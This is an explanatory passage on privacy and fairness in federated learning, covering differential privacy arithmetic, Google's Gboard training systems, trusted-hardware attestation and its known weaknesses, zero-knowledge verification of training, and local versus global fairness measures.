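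With $\varepsilon = 1$, and ignoring $\delta$, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a patient's record was in the training data can be at most 73% sure after seeing the model. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the attacker could be 99.995% sure, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Ponomareva and colleagues call values below ten reasonable and values below one strong. A value near ten may still be acceptable because the definition assumes an attacker who knows every other record, which real attackers usually don't.

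The guarantee also holds whatever people later do with the model, as long as they don't go back to the original data. Papers use different versions of the definition. Some researchers compare datasets where one person's data replaces another's, instead of adding or removing a person. A guarantee with the same $\varepsilon$ is then about twice as strong.

### Clipping and noise, step by step

Training with differential privacy limits how much each participant can change the total, then adds enough noise to hide a change of that size. Ponomareva and colleagues give the algorithm for individual records. For whole participants, one round works like this:

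1. Each participant computes its update and measures its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
2. If the length is greater than a limit $C$, called the clipping norm, the participant shrinks the whole update to length $C$. The update (3, 4) has length 5, so with $C = 1$ it becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. The server adds up the clipped updates. Adding or removing one participant now changes the total by at most $C$.
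4. The server adds noise to every entry of the total, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$. The number $\sigma$ is called the noise multiplier.
5. The server divides by the number of participants, $m$, and applies the result to the model.

Written as a formula, with $u_k$ for participant $k$'s update, the noisy average is

$$\bar{u} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{m} u_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u_k \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

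Every participant has equal weight here, because giving more weight to those with more records would let them change the total by more than $C$, which would require more noise.

The noise added to the total depends on the most that one participant could contribute, not on the number of participants, $m$. The noise on the average therefore has a standard deviation of $\sigma C / m$, which shrinks as more participants join. With a clipping norm $C$ of 1 and a noise multiplier $\sigma$ of 5, this is 5/1,000 = 0.005 for 1,000 participants and 5/10 = 0.5 for 10.

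Each clipped update has length at most 1, and a model has thousands or millions of weights, so a typical entry is far smaller than the noise, which is 0.5 with 10 participants. More rounds would average out some of the noise, but reducing it from 0.5 to 0.005 would take 10,000 times as many rounds, and every round uses up more of the privacy budget. Clipping and noise also limit what a model can learn from small groups of people and make it harder to trace a prediction back to its sources.

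### Who adds the noise?

If the server adds the noise, participants have to trust it to do so and not to misuse the exact updates or total it receives. Participants who don't trust the server can each add noise to their own update before sending it. If 1,000 participants each add noise with a standard deviation of 5, some of it cancels out, but the noise in the average still has a standard deviation of 5/√1,000, or about 0.158. That is about 32 times as much as when the server adds the noise.

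Secure aggregation allows a compromise in which each of the 1,000 participants adds noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.158 to their own update. That is too little noise to protect an update by itself, but the masks hide the individual updates, and the combined noise has a standard deviation of 5, the same as if the server had added it. If some participants drop out or cheat, however, the total has too little noise.

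| Who adds the noise | What the server sees | Noise on the average, 1,000 participants | Noise on the average, 10 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server | Exact updates, or their exact total under secure aggregation | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Each participant separately | Noisy individual updates | 0.158 | 1.58 |
| Participants jointly, under secure aggregation | Only the noisy total | 0.005 | 0.5 |

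Eichner and colleagues report that joint noise has in practice produced less accurate models than noise from the server, although these figures make the two look equally good. The best methods either pick participants at random and keep the choice secret, or keep a record of the noise from earlier rounds. Both are hard when no single party controls the noise.

Google has combined the two approaches. In June 2023 it launched a next-word model for US English on its Gboard keyboard. During training, phones added some noise under secure aggregation and the server added more. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that the model predicted as well as the previous one, which had used only the server's noise.

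### Protecting a record, a person or a hospital

A differential privacy guarantee covers whatever counts as one unit, and the same $\varepsilon$ can mean very different things depending on that choice.

If the unit of privacy is a record, the guarantee hides whether one particular scan or admission was in the data. A patient with many records gets less protection. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ per record, the guarantee for someone with 20 admissions could be as weak as $\varepsilon = 10$. If the unit is a person, the guarantee covers everything that person contributed. This requires linking each person's records, but in practice they can often be linked only by account or patient number, so someone treated at two hospitals under different numbers counts as two people.

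If the unit is an organisation, such as a hospital, the guarantee hides whether it took part, along with everything about its patients as a group. Ponomareva and colleagues note that training a large language model with this kind of guarantee typically takes at least tens of thousands of units. Tens of thousands of phones is a small dataset for a technology company, but a federation of that many hospitals would be very hard to assemble.

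With ten hospitals, hiding a whole hospital's contribution is usually infeasible, but hiding a single patient's is much more realistic. Each hospital can clip every patient's gradient, add noise to the total and send only the result. With 10,000 patients, a noise multiplier of 5 and a clipping norm of 1, the noise on that hospital's average has a standard deviation of 0.0005. This also protects patients from the server, because the hospital adds the noise before sending the update. But others may still learn about the hospital itself, for example that its death rate is unusually high.

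### Adding up the privacy cost

Training takes many rounds, and each one reveals a little more about those who take part. Adding up the $\varepsilon$ values gives a valid limit but greatly overstates the cost. Researchers therefore often keep count with zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which Bun and Steinke introduced in 2016. A process $M$ satisfies $\rho$-zCDP if, for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit and every $\alpha > 1$,

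$$D_\alpha\big(M(D)\,\|\,M(D')\big) \le \rho\,\alpha, \qquad D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\!\alpha}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$ measures how different two probability distributions are. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under one distribution than under the other.

The advantage is that the arithmetic becomes easy. One round with normally distributed noise costs $\rho = 1/(2\sigma^2)$, and the costs of several rounds simply add up. To convert the total back to the more familiar form, choose a $\delta$ and compute

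$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With a noise multiplier of 5, one round uses $\rho = 0.02$ of the privacy budget, which gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.98$ for $\delta = 10^{-5}$. A hospital that takes part in 100 rounds uses $\rho = 2$, or $\varepsilon \approx 11.6$. Adding up the $\varepsilon$ values for each round would instead give $\varepsilon \approx 98$.

*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) uses another variant, Gaussian differential privacy, for much of its analysis. For a single round, this variant's parameter is $\mu = 1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. The attacker's task is at least as hard as deciding whether one random number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on $\mu$. With a noise multiplier of 5, the centres are only a fifth of a standard deviation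 apart.

### Noise that cancels in later rounds

Choosing participants at random and keeping the choice secret reduces the privacy loss from each round, because an attacker can't be sure who took part. This is hard with phones, because the server can't control when they are available. DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) methods avoid the need for random selection by correlating the noise across rounds, so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise.

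Suppose the server adds noise $z_1$ to a weight in the first round and $z_2 - z_1/2$ in the second, which cancels half of the first round's noise. After two rounds the model contains $z_1/2 + z_2$, instead of the $z_1 + z_2$ that independent noise would have left. If each $z$ has a variance of 1, the total noise has a variance of 1.25 instead of 2.

However, the second round also reveals something about $z_1$. To give the same protection to a phone that takes part once, the server has to raise the variance of every $z$ to 1.25. The model's noise then has a variance of 1.25 after the first round, compared with 1 for independent noise, and about 1.56 after the second, compared with 2. Early models are a little worse and later ones are better. Real systems use optimised correlations over thousands of rounds and gain much more.

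When a phone takes part now matters. With independent noise, taking part twice uses twice as much of the privacy budget as taking part once, whichever rounds they are. If the example continues the same way for a third round, and each $z$ has a variance of 1, a phone that joins rounds 1 and 3 uses 2.8 times the budget of one round with independent noise. A phone that joins rounds 1 and 2 uses 3.8 times as much, because the noise protecting its two contributions overlaps more. So it is best for each phone to take part only a few times, with long gaps in between.

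Daly and colleagues report how much this helps in practice. Google's older system let a phone take part once every six days. After 5,000 rounds of training an English keyboard model, a phone could have joined up to 8 rounds, with as few as 561 rounds between them. The newer system, which collects encrypted data first and trains on it in secure hardware, can plan the whole schedule in advance. With 11.8 million uploads and 6,500 used per round, no phone's data had to appear in more than 3 rounds, spaced at least 1,822 rounds apart. To reach the same privacy guarantee ($\rho = 0.232$), the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old one would have needed 9.54.

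### What it costs in accuracy on phones

Google then tested models from the new system on Gboard users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The best model had a privacy budget of $\rho = 0.215$, compared with 0.641 for the model in use at the time. People typed about as fast with it and changed its suggestions about as often. This evidence is strong because it comes from millions of people using the product. The new $\rho$ is about three times smaller, as Daly and colleagues report, but converting to $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-8}$ gives a reduction of less than half, from about 7.5 to 4.2.

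The test doesn't show how much differential privacy itself reduces performance, because both models had it. An earlier comparison comes closer to showing this. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* reports that a US English model with differential privacy performed almost as well as a previous one trained without it, although Google had first trained the new model on public web text. These are small models by current standards, with at most 10 million weights in the new system so far.

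Differential privacy seems to reduce accuracy more in speech recognition. *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2023) estimates that protecting each speaker with $\varepsilon = 7.2$ would raise the word error rate by 1.3 percentage points with a large population of speakers. With a smaller population and $\varepsilon = 4.5$, the estimated increase is 4.6 points. Both estimates are extrapolated from smaller experiments.

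### What it costs in accuracy in hospitals

Tertulino (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction*, simulated a federation of five care units using records from one large US hospital. The model predicted which patients would die in hospital, using data from 466,351 admissions. Each unit clipped the gradient of every training record and added noise with a multiplier of 1.5. The resulting $\varepsilon$ ranged from 1.19 for the emergency department, by far the largest unit, to 9.12 for labour and delivery.

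Adding noise barely changed the most common measure of performance, the chance that the model ranked a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, which went from 0.898 to 0.896. But few patients die, and the model's warnings became less reliable. The share of flagged patients who died fell from 22% to 14%. The model also caught more of the deaths (67%, up from 44%), so part of this drop comes from flagging more people. A measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds still fell from 0.255 to 0.215. That is about twice the usual variation between runs, so the loss is probably real but its size is uncertain. Training took four times as long because the computer had to clip each record's gradient separately.

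The privacy guarantee is also weaker than the stated $\varepsilon$ suggests, because it covers one row of training data and a single patient could influence many rows. Many patients had several admissions. Tertulino also compensated for the small number of deaths by adding artificial rows that blended the records of similar patients who had died, so the guarantee is weakest for those patients.

Tertulino estimates that with five participants, a simple version that protected a whole care unit instead would have had an $\varepsilon$ between 100,000 and 1,000,000, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

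Experiments on medical images show a similar problem when the federation is tiny and each participant adds a fixed amount of noise. With two participants, *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) reports 55.2% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 100$, compared with 78.6% for a model trained on pooled data without noise. Accuracy rose to 70.2% at $\varepsilon = 500$ and 75.6% at $\varepsilon = 2{,}000$. Even the strictest of these settings, which left accuracy 23 percentage points below the pooled model, gives no meaningful guarantee, because it allows a result to be $e^{100}$ times as likely with someone's data as without it.

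Other medical results look much better. *An Enhanced Privacy-preserving Federated Few-shot Learning Framework for Respiratory Disease Diagnosis* (2025) reports 81.7% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 84.3% at $\varepsilon = 4$. At $\varepsilon = 16$, precision was only 1% lower than without privacy protection. Before using these figures to forecast results for its own federation, a hospital would need to check that $\varepsilon$ applies to the same unit, because an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for a single recording is a much weaker guarantee than an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for all twenty recordings from one patient.

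## Can outsiders check what the server does?

When the server is responsible for adding noise, participants are protected only if it actually does so. They can't tell from the finished model, because a model trained with noise looks much like any other, only slightly worse. A promise to delete uploads is just as hard to check. Daly and colleagues explain that with Google's older system for training its Gboard keyboard, phone owners could inspect the software on their own phones with a lot of effort, but they couldn't verify anything that ran on the server.

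Participants who don't want to rely on a promise can add the noise themselves, but this works much less well. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google looks for new words that people type on Gboard. Phones used to add noise before uploading. The search took weeks, and the guarantee against a server that looked at the uploads was only ε = 10 per phone per day. Google then moved the noise to a server whose software outsiders can inspect. The guarantee improved to ε ≈ 1.1 per phone per week, and the search found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. In September 2026, Daly and colleagues described a similar system for training Gboard's language models.

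### How a server proves which program it is running

The system depends on trusted execution environments, which are processors that encrypt a program's memory so that neither the machine's operator nor its operating system can read it. Google uses two versions, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which protect a whole virtual machine.

Encrypted memory doesn't help if the program inside it is malicious, so the processor also has to prove which program it is running, a process called attestation. *SNPGuard* (2024) explains that each AMD chip has its own signing key, derived from secrets in the chip's fuses. When the virtual machine starts, the chip hashes the first software it loads, producing a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of that software. That software then fingerprints the next layer before starting it, and so on up to the application. The phone checks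 that the signatures lead back to the chip maker and that the fingerprints match the expected ones.

Google publishes the source code with build instructions because a fingerprint doesn't show what a program does. Outsiders can compile the code themselves and see whether they get the same fingerprint.

### From the phone to the finished model

Training a keyboard model then works like this:

1. Engineers write the training program and put its full text into an access policy, along with the fingerprints of the software that may run it. Google publishes the policy in a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.
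2. A key management service, which itself runs in trusted hardware, creates a public key for encrypting data and a private key for decrypting it.
3. The phone downloads the public key and the policy. It also gets short proofs that the policy and the key service's software are both in the log. If either proof is missing, it uploads nothing.
4. The phone encrypts its training data, ties the data to the policy and uploads everything. It has no further work to do.
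5. Google starts the training machines. The key service checks their attestation against the policy and releases the decryption key only if they match.
6. The program trains the model, adds noise and releases only the noisy results.
7. When the key expires, the key service erases it, and nobody can decrypt the uploads any more.

Without the log, Google could show most phones an honest policy and a few phones a different one. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain that the log prevents this because phones accept only policies that everybody can see. But Eichner and colleagues accept that whoever writes a published policy might be malicious or make a mistake. They promise only that users or auditors could detect this, which requires somebody to read the log. Google has published a guide for doing so, but Daly and colleagues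 report no outside inspection of the keyboard system.

The key service also keeps a record of what each program has released. Otherwise an operator could train twice on the same data with fresh noise and average the results, which would remove some of the noise. Suppose a program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. It can restart from a state it saved after round 200 or later, but not from an earlier one, because it would then release the round-200 model again. Restarting the key service to wipe this record would also destroy the keys.

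Deletion is harder to guarantee. The key service has no trustworthy clock, so it uses the time that Google's machines report. If that time is far off, phones stop uploading, which gives Google a reason to keep it accurate. But Cheu and colleagues call the expiry "best-effort" and say that outsiders can't verify it.

Google may also load private code that processes each person's data separately before the noise is added, since the differential privacy guarantee holds whatever that code does. An outsider can then verify how much the model could reveal about one person, but not exactly what Google was trying to learn. The public privacy budget may be only an upper limit. In the sample policy that Daly and colleagues print, the program stops if the total would exceed ρ = 0.58, and outsiders would have to trust Google about any lower figure.

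### Is this still federated learning?

Phones in the old system computed gradients and sent those. In the new system, they send encrypted training data, and Google's servers compute the gradients. This goes further than the design Eichner and colleagues proposed in 2024 for keyboards and similar uses, which kept the gradient calculation on the phone and mentioned server-side training only as a future possibility.

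Daly and colleagues call the new system federated learning because it fits Google's 2024 definition, which concerns control over data rather than its location. This is reasonable, because gradients can reveal training data even if the data stay on the phone, and the old server could read each phone's gradients unless secure aggregation hid them. The new server's operator sees only the results that the program releases, and before uploading, the phone can identify which programs may ever use its data.

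The main argument against the new system is that a failure would do more damage, because someone who breaks the hardware's protection gets the training data directly, without having to reconstruct it from gradients. People have also heard for years that federated learning means their data stay on their phones, but the new system seems closer to centralised training with strict and mostly checkable limits on what the operator can do than to what the term originally meant.

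### What changed in practice

Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on a Japanese keyboard model, with 3,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions each. Over 38 days, the old system found 35.5 million phones that were charging and on wi-fi, but only 8.5 million contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Phones rarely failed to upload because they had much less to do.

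Both runs needed 19.5 million contributions in total. The old system used each contributing phone about 2.3 times on average, and the new one used each upload about 1.1 times. The old system also favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular hours, while the new one used all its uploads equally. Phones that are rarely on a charger and wi-fi at the same time can still miss out.

The English model that Google tested on live Gboard users took three weeks to train, while the model it was tested against took two months. At the stricter δ = 10⁻¹⁰, its privacy budget is ε ≈ 4.7, down from about 8.3.

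The system was built partly to train models too large for phones, but it hasn't yet done so. Daly and colleagues say much larger models may need graphics processors and faster communication between the training machines.

### How the hardware can fail

Trusted hardware encrypts what a program stores but doesn't fully hide which parts of memory it uses. Whoever controls the host machine can see which 4-kilobyte page the program is using, and can narrow this down to 64 bytes by watching the processor's cache. If a program keeps a separate counter for each word, for example, the location it updates may reveal which word a phone sent. Adding noise to the final result doesn't prevent these leaks, called side channels, because they happen before the program adds the noise.

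*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Google and the German research centre CISPA, tested for such leaks on AMD hardware. It found one in the public code behind a system Google had deployed to count common items across phones. In a separate test, where the attacker could also submit code to run on the protected data, the team extracted 497 kilobits per second. They didn't test the newer keyboard training system. AMD, Intel and Arm all exclude cache and memory-page leaks from what they promise to prevent, so whoever writes the program has to deal with them. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap on Intel TDX.

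Physical attacks may be worse. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers attached equipment to the memory of up-to-date machines and extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an operator could make any program look like the approved one. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model. This exclusion matters a lot here because the company outsiders want to check probably has physical access to the machines. Eichner and colleagues exclude such attacks too, saying they take great skill and have no known fix. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the service provider don't collude.

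Still, trusted hardware is better than a promise alone. Eichner and colleagues argue that the privacy claims hold as long as either the hardware works or the people running the system are honest. To misuse the data, someone would have to find a flaw in the hardware and be in a position to exploit it.

Outside reviews can find problems that a published log doesn't make obvious. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed Private AI Compute, a different Google system built on trusted hardware, and found that an attacker might identify users from the timing of their requests. Google replied that the risk was theoretical because so many people use the system at once that it is hard to match requests to individuals.

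The phone's software may now be harder to check than the server's. Eichner and colleagues noted in 2024 that the phone's code has to fit into apps that may be proprietary, and that outsiders may not be able to rebuild these apps and compare fingerprints.

### Proofs that don't depend on a chip maker

At least newer trusted hardware doesn't slow training much. In *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, Casella (2025) trained image classifiers across three participants and a server, and found that Intel TDX made training take at most 1.5 times as long. SGX, an older Intel technology, roughly doubled the time.

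Cryptographic proofs are usually much slower, but they rely on mathematics instead of a manufacturer's honesty. A zero-knowledge proof convinces anyone who checks it that a calculation is correct, without revealing the private numbers that went into it. Such proofs often start with a commitment, which fixes a number without showing it. The version that Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, use is

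$$c = mG + oH$$

where $m$ is the number, $o$ is a random number that hides it, and $G$ and $H$ are public elements of a mathematical group. The group makes it practically impossible to find a different $m$ and $o$ that give the same $c$.

These commitments can be added together. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla publish commitments to their updates, which are 5, 3 and 4. The sum of the three commitments is a commitment to 12, and its $o$ is the sum of their random numbers. A server that announces 13 can't produce an $o$ that fits, so anyone can see that the total is wrong.

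Checking a sum can take very little computation. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) reports 18 milliseconds of computation per participant, for 1,000 participants with updates of 20,000 numbers, where an earlier scheme took almost 12 seconds. The proof that Hafezi and colleagues use for very large groups is also small, at less than 60 KB. However, the sum can be correct even if somebody made up some of the updates.

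Lesaignoux and colleagues therefore have the server filter out suspicious updates and prove that it did so correctly. The server compares the direction of each update with that of the average, drops updates whose similarity is below a threshold and averages the rest. Participants can also prove that every entry in their own update is in the permitted range and that the rescaled update has the right length. These proofs catch malformed updates, but an invented update in the right format would still pass.

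The proof also can't show that the filtering rule is fair. Lesaignoux and colleagues note that without an extra test, their method could exclude up to half of the participants even when all of them are honest. The method hides who was excluded, even from the participants, so that attackers can't learn how to stay just above the threshold. A hospital with unusual patients might therefore never find out that its contribution was left out of the model.

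Participants can also prove results about how well the model performs on their data without revealing the data, as in *ZKP-FedEval* (2025). In its tests, the server's checking time grew in proportion to the number of participants, up to 50. Such a proof shows that the calculation was right, but not that the test records describe real people.

Proving that someone trained a model correctly is much harder than proving that they added numbers correctly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training takes a long time, often involves randomness and depends at each step on what came before. The most relevant system for differential privacy is VeriDP, which proves that each training step clipped the gradients and added the declared noise. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that it takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core,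 for models of up to 11.2 million parameters, which is about the size of Google's keyboard models. If each of the 19.5 million contributions to the Japanese model took as long as one example, the proofs would take one core between 11 weeks and five years. A large company could spread the work over many cores, though Xia and colleagues say that memory is the main limit.

Even proofs of fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model, are slow for language models with billions of parameters. In one system that Xia and colleagues review, proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per step, so proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about two to four days. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses, without proving the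 training steps.

| Check | What it proves | Measured cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable sum (*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*) | The server added the updates correctly | 18 ms per participant and about 0.65 s on two servers, for 1,000 participants | Whether the updates are genuine |
| Verifiable filtering, with optional proofs from participants (Lesaignoux and colleagues) | The server followed its filtering and averaging rule; updates are well formed | Minutes to create and check the proofs | Whether participants really trained; whether the rule is fair |
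| Private training (VeriDP, in Xia and colleagues' review) | Each step clipped the gradients and added the declared noise | 0.34–8.5 s per example | Whether the training data are genuine |
| Fine-tuning (Xia and colleagues' review) | Each step used the committed data and weights | 122–249 s per step, for 3 to 13 billion parameters | Whether the committed data are genuine or suitable |
| Result of training (*zkLLMPoT*) | The model reaches a claimed score on the auditor's inputs | 41–131 s, added up from tests of separate operations on artificial data | How the developer trained the model, and on what data |

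None of these proofs of training hides the data from whoever produces the proof. A server has to see the gradients to prove that it clipped them, and the server in Lesaignoux and colleagues' system sees every update. A proof could therefore replace attestation as evidence of what the server did, but the server would still need encrypted memory to keep its operator from reading people's data.

Google has combined the two approaches for a simpler task, measuring how well Android's on-device safety features work. The system, described in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), runs a secure aggregation protocol inside trusted hardware. Individual values stay encrypted even there, so breaking the hardware wouldn't expose them. This works because the server only needs to add the values up. But to train a keyboard model in the new system, the server has to compute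 gradients from people's data, so the program inside the hardware must be able to read it.

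## What counts as fair in a federation, and where does bias come from?

A server can prove that it averaged every update correctly and still produce a model that turns down more women than men for loans. Whether this makes the federation unfair depends on the definition of fairness. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, reviewed 121 papers and found four definitions.

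In some papers, a federation is fair if the model works about equally well for every participant. This is participant fairness, which researchers usually measure by how much accuracy varies between participants or by the accuracy for the worst-off participant. In other papers, fairness means that every participant has a fair chance of joining the training. Almost a third of the papers are about rewards, where fairness means that participants who contribute more get more in return. Group fairness applies to groups of people, such as men and women, rather than to participants.

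A federation can have participant fairness without group fairness. Suppose two hospitals each have 800 male and 200 female patients, and the model predicts correctly for 760 of the men and 140 of the women at each. Its accuracy is 90% at both hospitals, but it is 95% for men and only 70% for women.

Rewarding participants for their contributions can harm patients. Taik and colleagues point out that some reward schemes give a worse model to participants who contribute little. A rural clinic might contribute little because it has few patients or old equipment, and its patients would then get worse predictions.

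### Measuring the gap between groups

Two measures of group fairness are common. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, define them as follows, where $A$ is a person's group, $Y$ the true outcome and $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction, with 1 as the favourable answer:

$$\Delta^{DP} = \max_{a,a'} \big|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a')\big|$$

$$\Delta^{EO} = \max_{a,a',y} \big|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a', Y=y)\big|$$

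The demographic parity gap, $\Delta^{DP}$, is the difference between groups in how often they get the favourable answer. The equalised odds gap, $\Delta^{EO}$, measures this difference separately for people with each true outcome and takes the larger value. Both range from 0, which is perfectly fair by that measure, to 1.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay it. The model's approvals look like this:

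| | Would repay | Approved | Wouldn't repay | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Women | 40 | 28 (70%) | 60 | 12 (20%) |

The model approves 56% of the men and 40% of the women, so the demographic parity gap is 0.16. Approval rates for men and women differ by 10 percentage points among people who would repay and are equal among those who wouldn't, so the equalised odds gap is 0.10.

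The two measures can conflict. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 60 men and 40 women. Its equalised odds gap would be 0, but its demographic parity gap would rise to 0.20. To close that gap, the bank would have to reject men who would repay or approve women who wouldn't. As Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, critics say that demographic parity ignores individual merit, while its defenders value it where the aim is to offset systemic bias. No calculation can show which side is right about a particular loan or treatment.

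### Fair at each bank, unfair overall

With pooled data there is one fairness gap to measure, but a federation has a global gap, measured over all participants' data together, and a local gap for each participant. In *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025) limit the global equalised odds gap to $\epsilon_0$ and the gap among participant $c$'s own people to $\epsilon_c$. In a network of hospitals, the local gap affects patients most directly because they encounter the model at one hospital, but a regulator responsible for the whole network may care more about the global gap.

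*Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) shows how much local and global fairness can differ. Suppose two banks have 1,000 customers each. At the first, 90% of the customers are women, and at the second, 90% are men. The model approves loans for everyone at the second bank and nobody at the first. Each bank treats its male and female customers alike, so both local gaps are 0. But overall, 900 of the 1,000 men get a loan and only 100 of the 1,000 women do, which is a global demographic parity gap of 0.8.

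Hamman and Dutta measure disparity in bits, meaning how much the model's decision reveals about a person's sex. With equal numbers of men and women, the maximum is 1 bit, which would let an observer work out everyone's sex from the decisions. Here, someone who sees an approval can guess "man" and be right 90% of the time, so the global disparity is

$$1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

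The reverse can also happen. Suppose half of each bank's customers are women, and the model approves only the men at the first bank and only the women at the second. Overall, half of the men and half of the women get a loan, so the global disparity is 0. But each bank discriminates as much as possible, and the local disparity is 1 bit.

A federation therefore can't calculate its global gap by averaging the local ones. Salazar and colleagues suggest that participants evaluate the model themselves and send aggregated statistics to the server. For demographic parity, these would have to be counts that the server can add up, such as "100 women, 100 approved". If the two banks in the first example sent only their local gaps, the server would receive two zeros and couldn't calculate the global gap.

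### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

Hamman and Dutta split both kinds of disparity into parts. Let $Z$ be a person's sex, $S$ the participant that holds their data and $I$ the mutual information, which is the amount one thing reveals about another. Then

$$\underbrace{I(Z;\hat{Y})}_{\text{global}} = \text{unique} + \text{redundant}, \qquad \underbrace{I(Z;\hat{Y}\mid S)}_{\text{local}} = \text{unique} + \text{masked}.$$

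Unique disparity appears both in the global figure and within each participant, as when both banks approve only men. Redundant disparity appears only in the global figure, because decisions depend on the bank and each bank's customers are mostly of one sex. Masked disparity appears only within each participant, because opposite biases cancel out in the global figure.

| Who gets a loan | Global | Local | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
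|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only men, at both banks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone at the bank with 90% men, nobody at the bank with 90% women | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Men at one bank, women at the other | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Most real cases are mixtures, so the split needs a definition that works for those too. Hamman and Dutta consider every possible population in which sex is related to the decisions, and sex is related to the banks, exactly as in the real data. They define the unique disparity as the smallest local disparity in any of these populations. Subtracting it from the real global disparity gives the redundant part, and subtracting it from the real local disparity gives the masked part.

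The theorems follow from the fact that none of the three parts can be negative. If every participant removes its local disparity, the remaining global disparity equals the redundant part, so local fairness produces global fairness only if the redundant part is zero. The redundant part is always zero when every participant has the same proportion of men and women, but a federation usually can't choose its members' customers. If the global disparity is removed instead, the masked part remains among each participant's customers.

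The theorems show that one kind of fairness doesn't guarantee the other. A model can still have both, as one that approved everybody would, but requiring both limits accuracy. Hamman and Dutta calculate that for artificial data divided like the first pair of banks, with 90% women on one side and 90% men on the other, a model that is perfectly fair both globally and locally can be right at most 64% of the time.

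They also trained models to predict who earns more than $50,000, using the Adult dataset of 1994 US census records split between two participants. When women made up a third of each participant's data, global and local disparity were both 0.034 bits, all of it unique. When women made up half of one participant's data and about a sixth of the other's, the totals hardly changed, at 0.041 and 0.037 bits, but only 0.002 bits of either was unique. The two problems were now almost entirely separate, though a federation that looked only at the totals might expect one correction to fix both. With a more extreme split, penalising unfairness during each participant's training made both totals worse.

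Hamman and Dutta's local figure is also an average weighted by participant size. A clinic with 1% of the patients and a disparity of 0.5 bits would add only 0.005 bits to it. Duan and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each participant a separate tolerance.

### Where bias comes from

Some bias is in the data before training starts. If a clinic's doctors have tended to miss heart disease in women, its records label some sick women as healthy, and a model trained on those records learns to do the same. *Bias in Federated Learning* (Benmalek and Seddiki, 2024) lists this kind of unequal labelling among the main sources of bias. Averaging the model with those from other clinics helps if their doctors make different mistakes, but not if they all make the same one. If the data were pooled, a developer could at least compare the clinics' labels.

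Unequal participation is another source of bias. Taik and colleagues explain that servers usually discard updates that miss each round's deadline. Many methods for choosing participants also favour fast, well-connected phones, because this speeds up training. Old phones may not be able to run a large model. If poorer people tend to have older phones, the model learns less from them, even if no one chose to leave them out. Google's older keyboard system, for example, favoured phones that were often available.

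Taik and colleagues say that weighting participants by their number of records also amplifies bias, because large participants dominate the model. But training on pooled records would give a small hospital's patients just as little influence, so the weighting mostly preserves an imbalance that would exist anyway. Weighting hospitals equally would give the small hospital more influence and make each patient at a larger hospital count for less.

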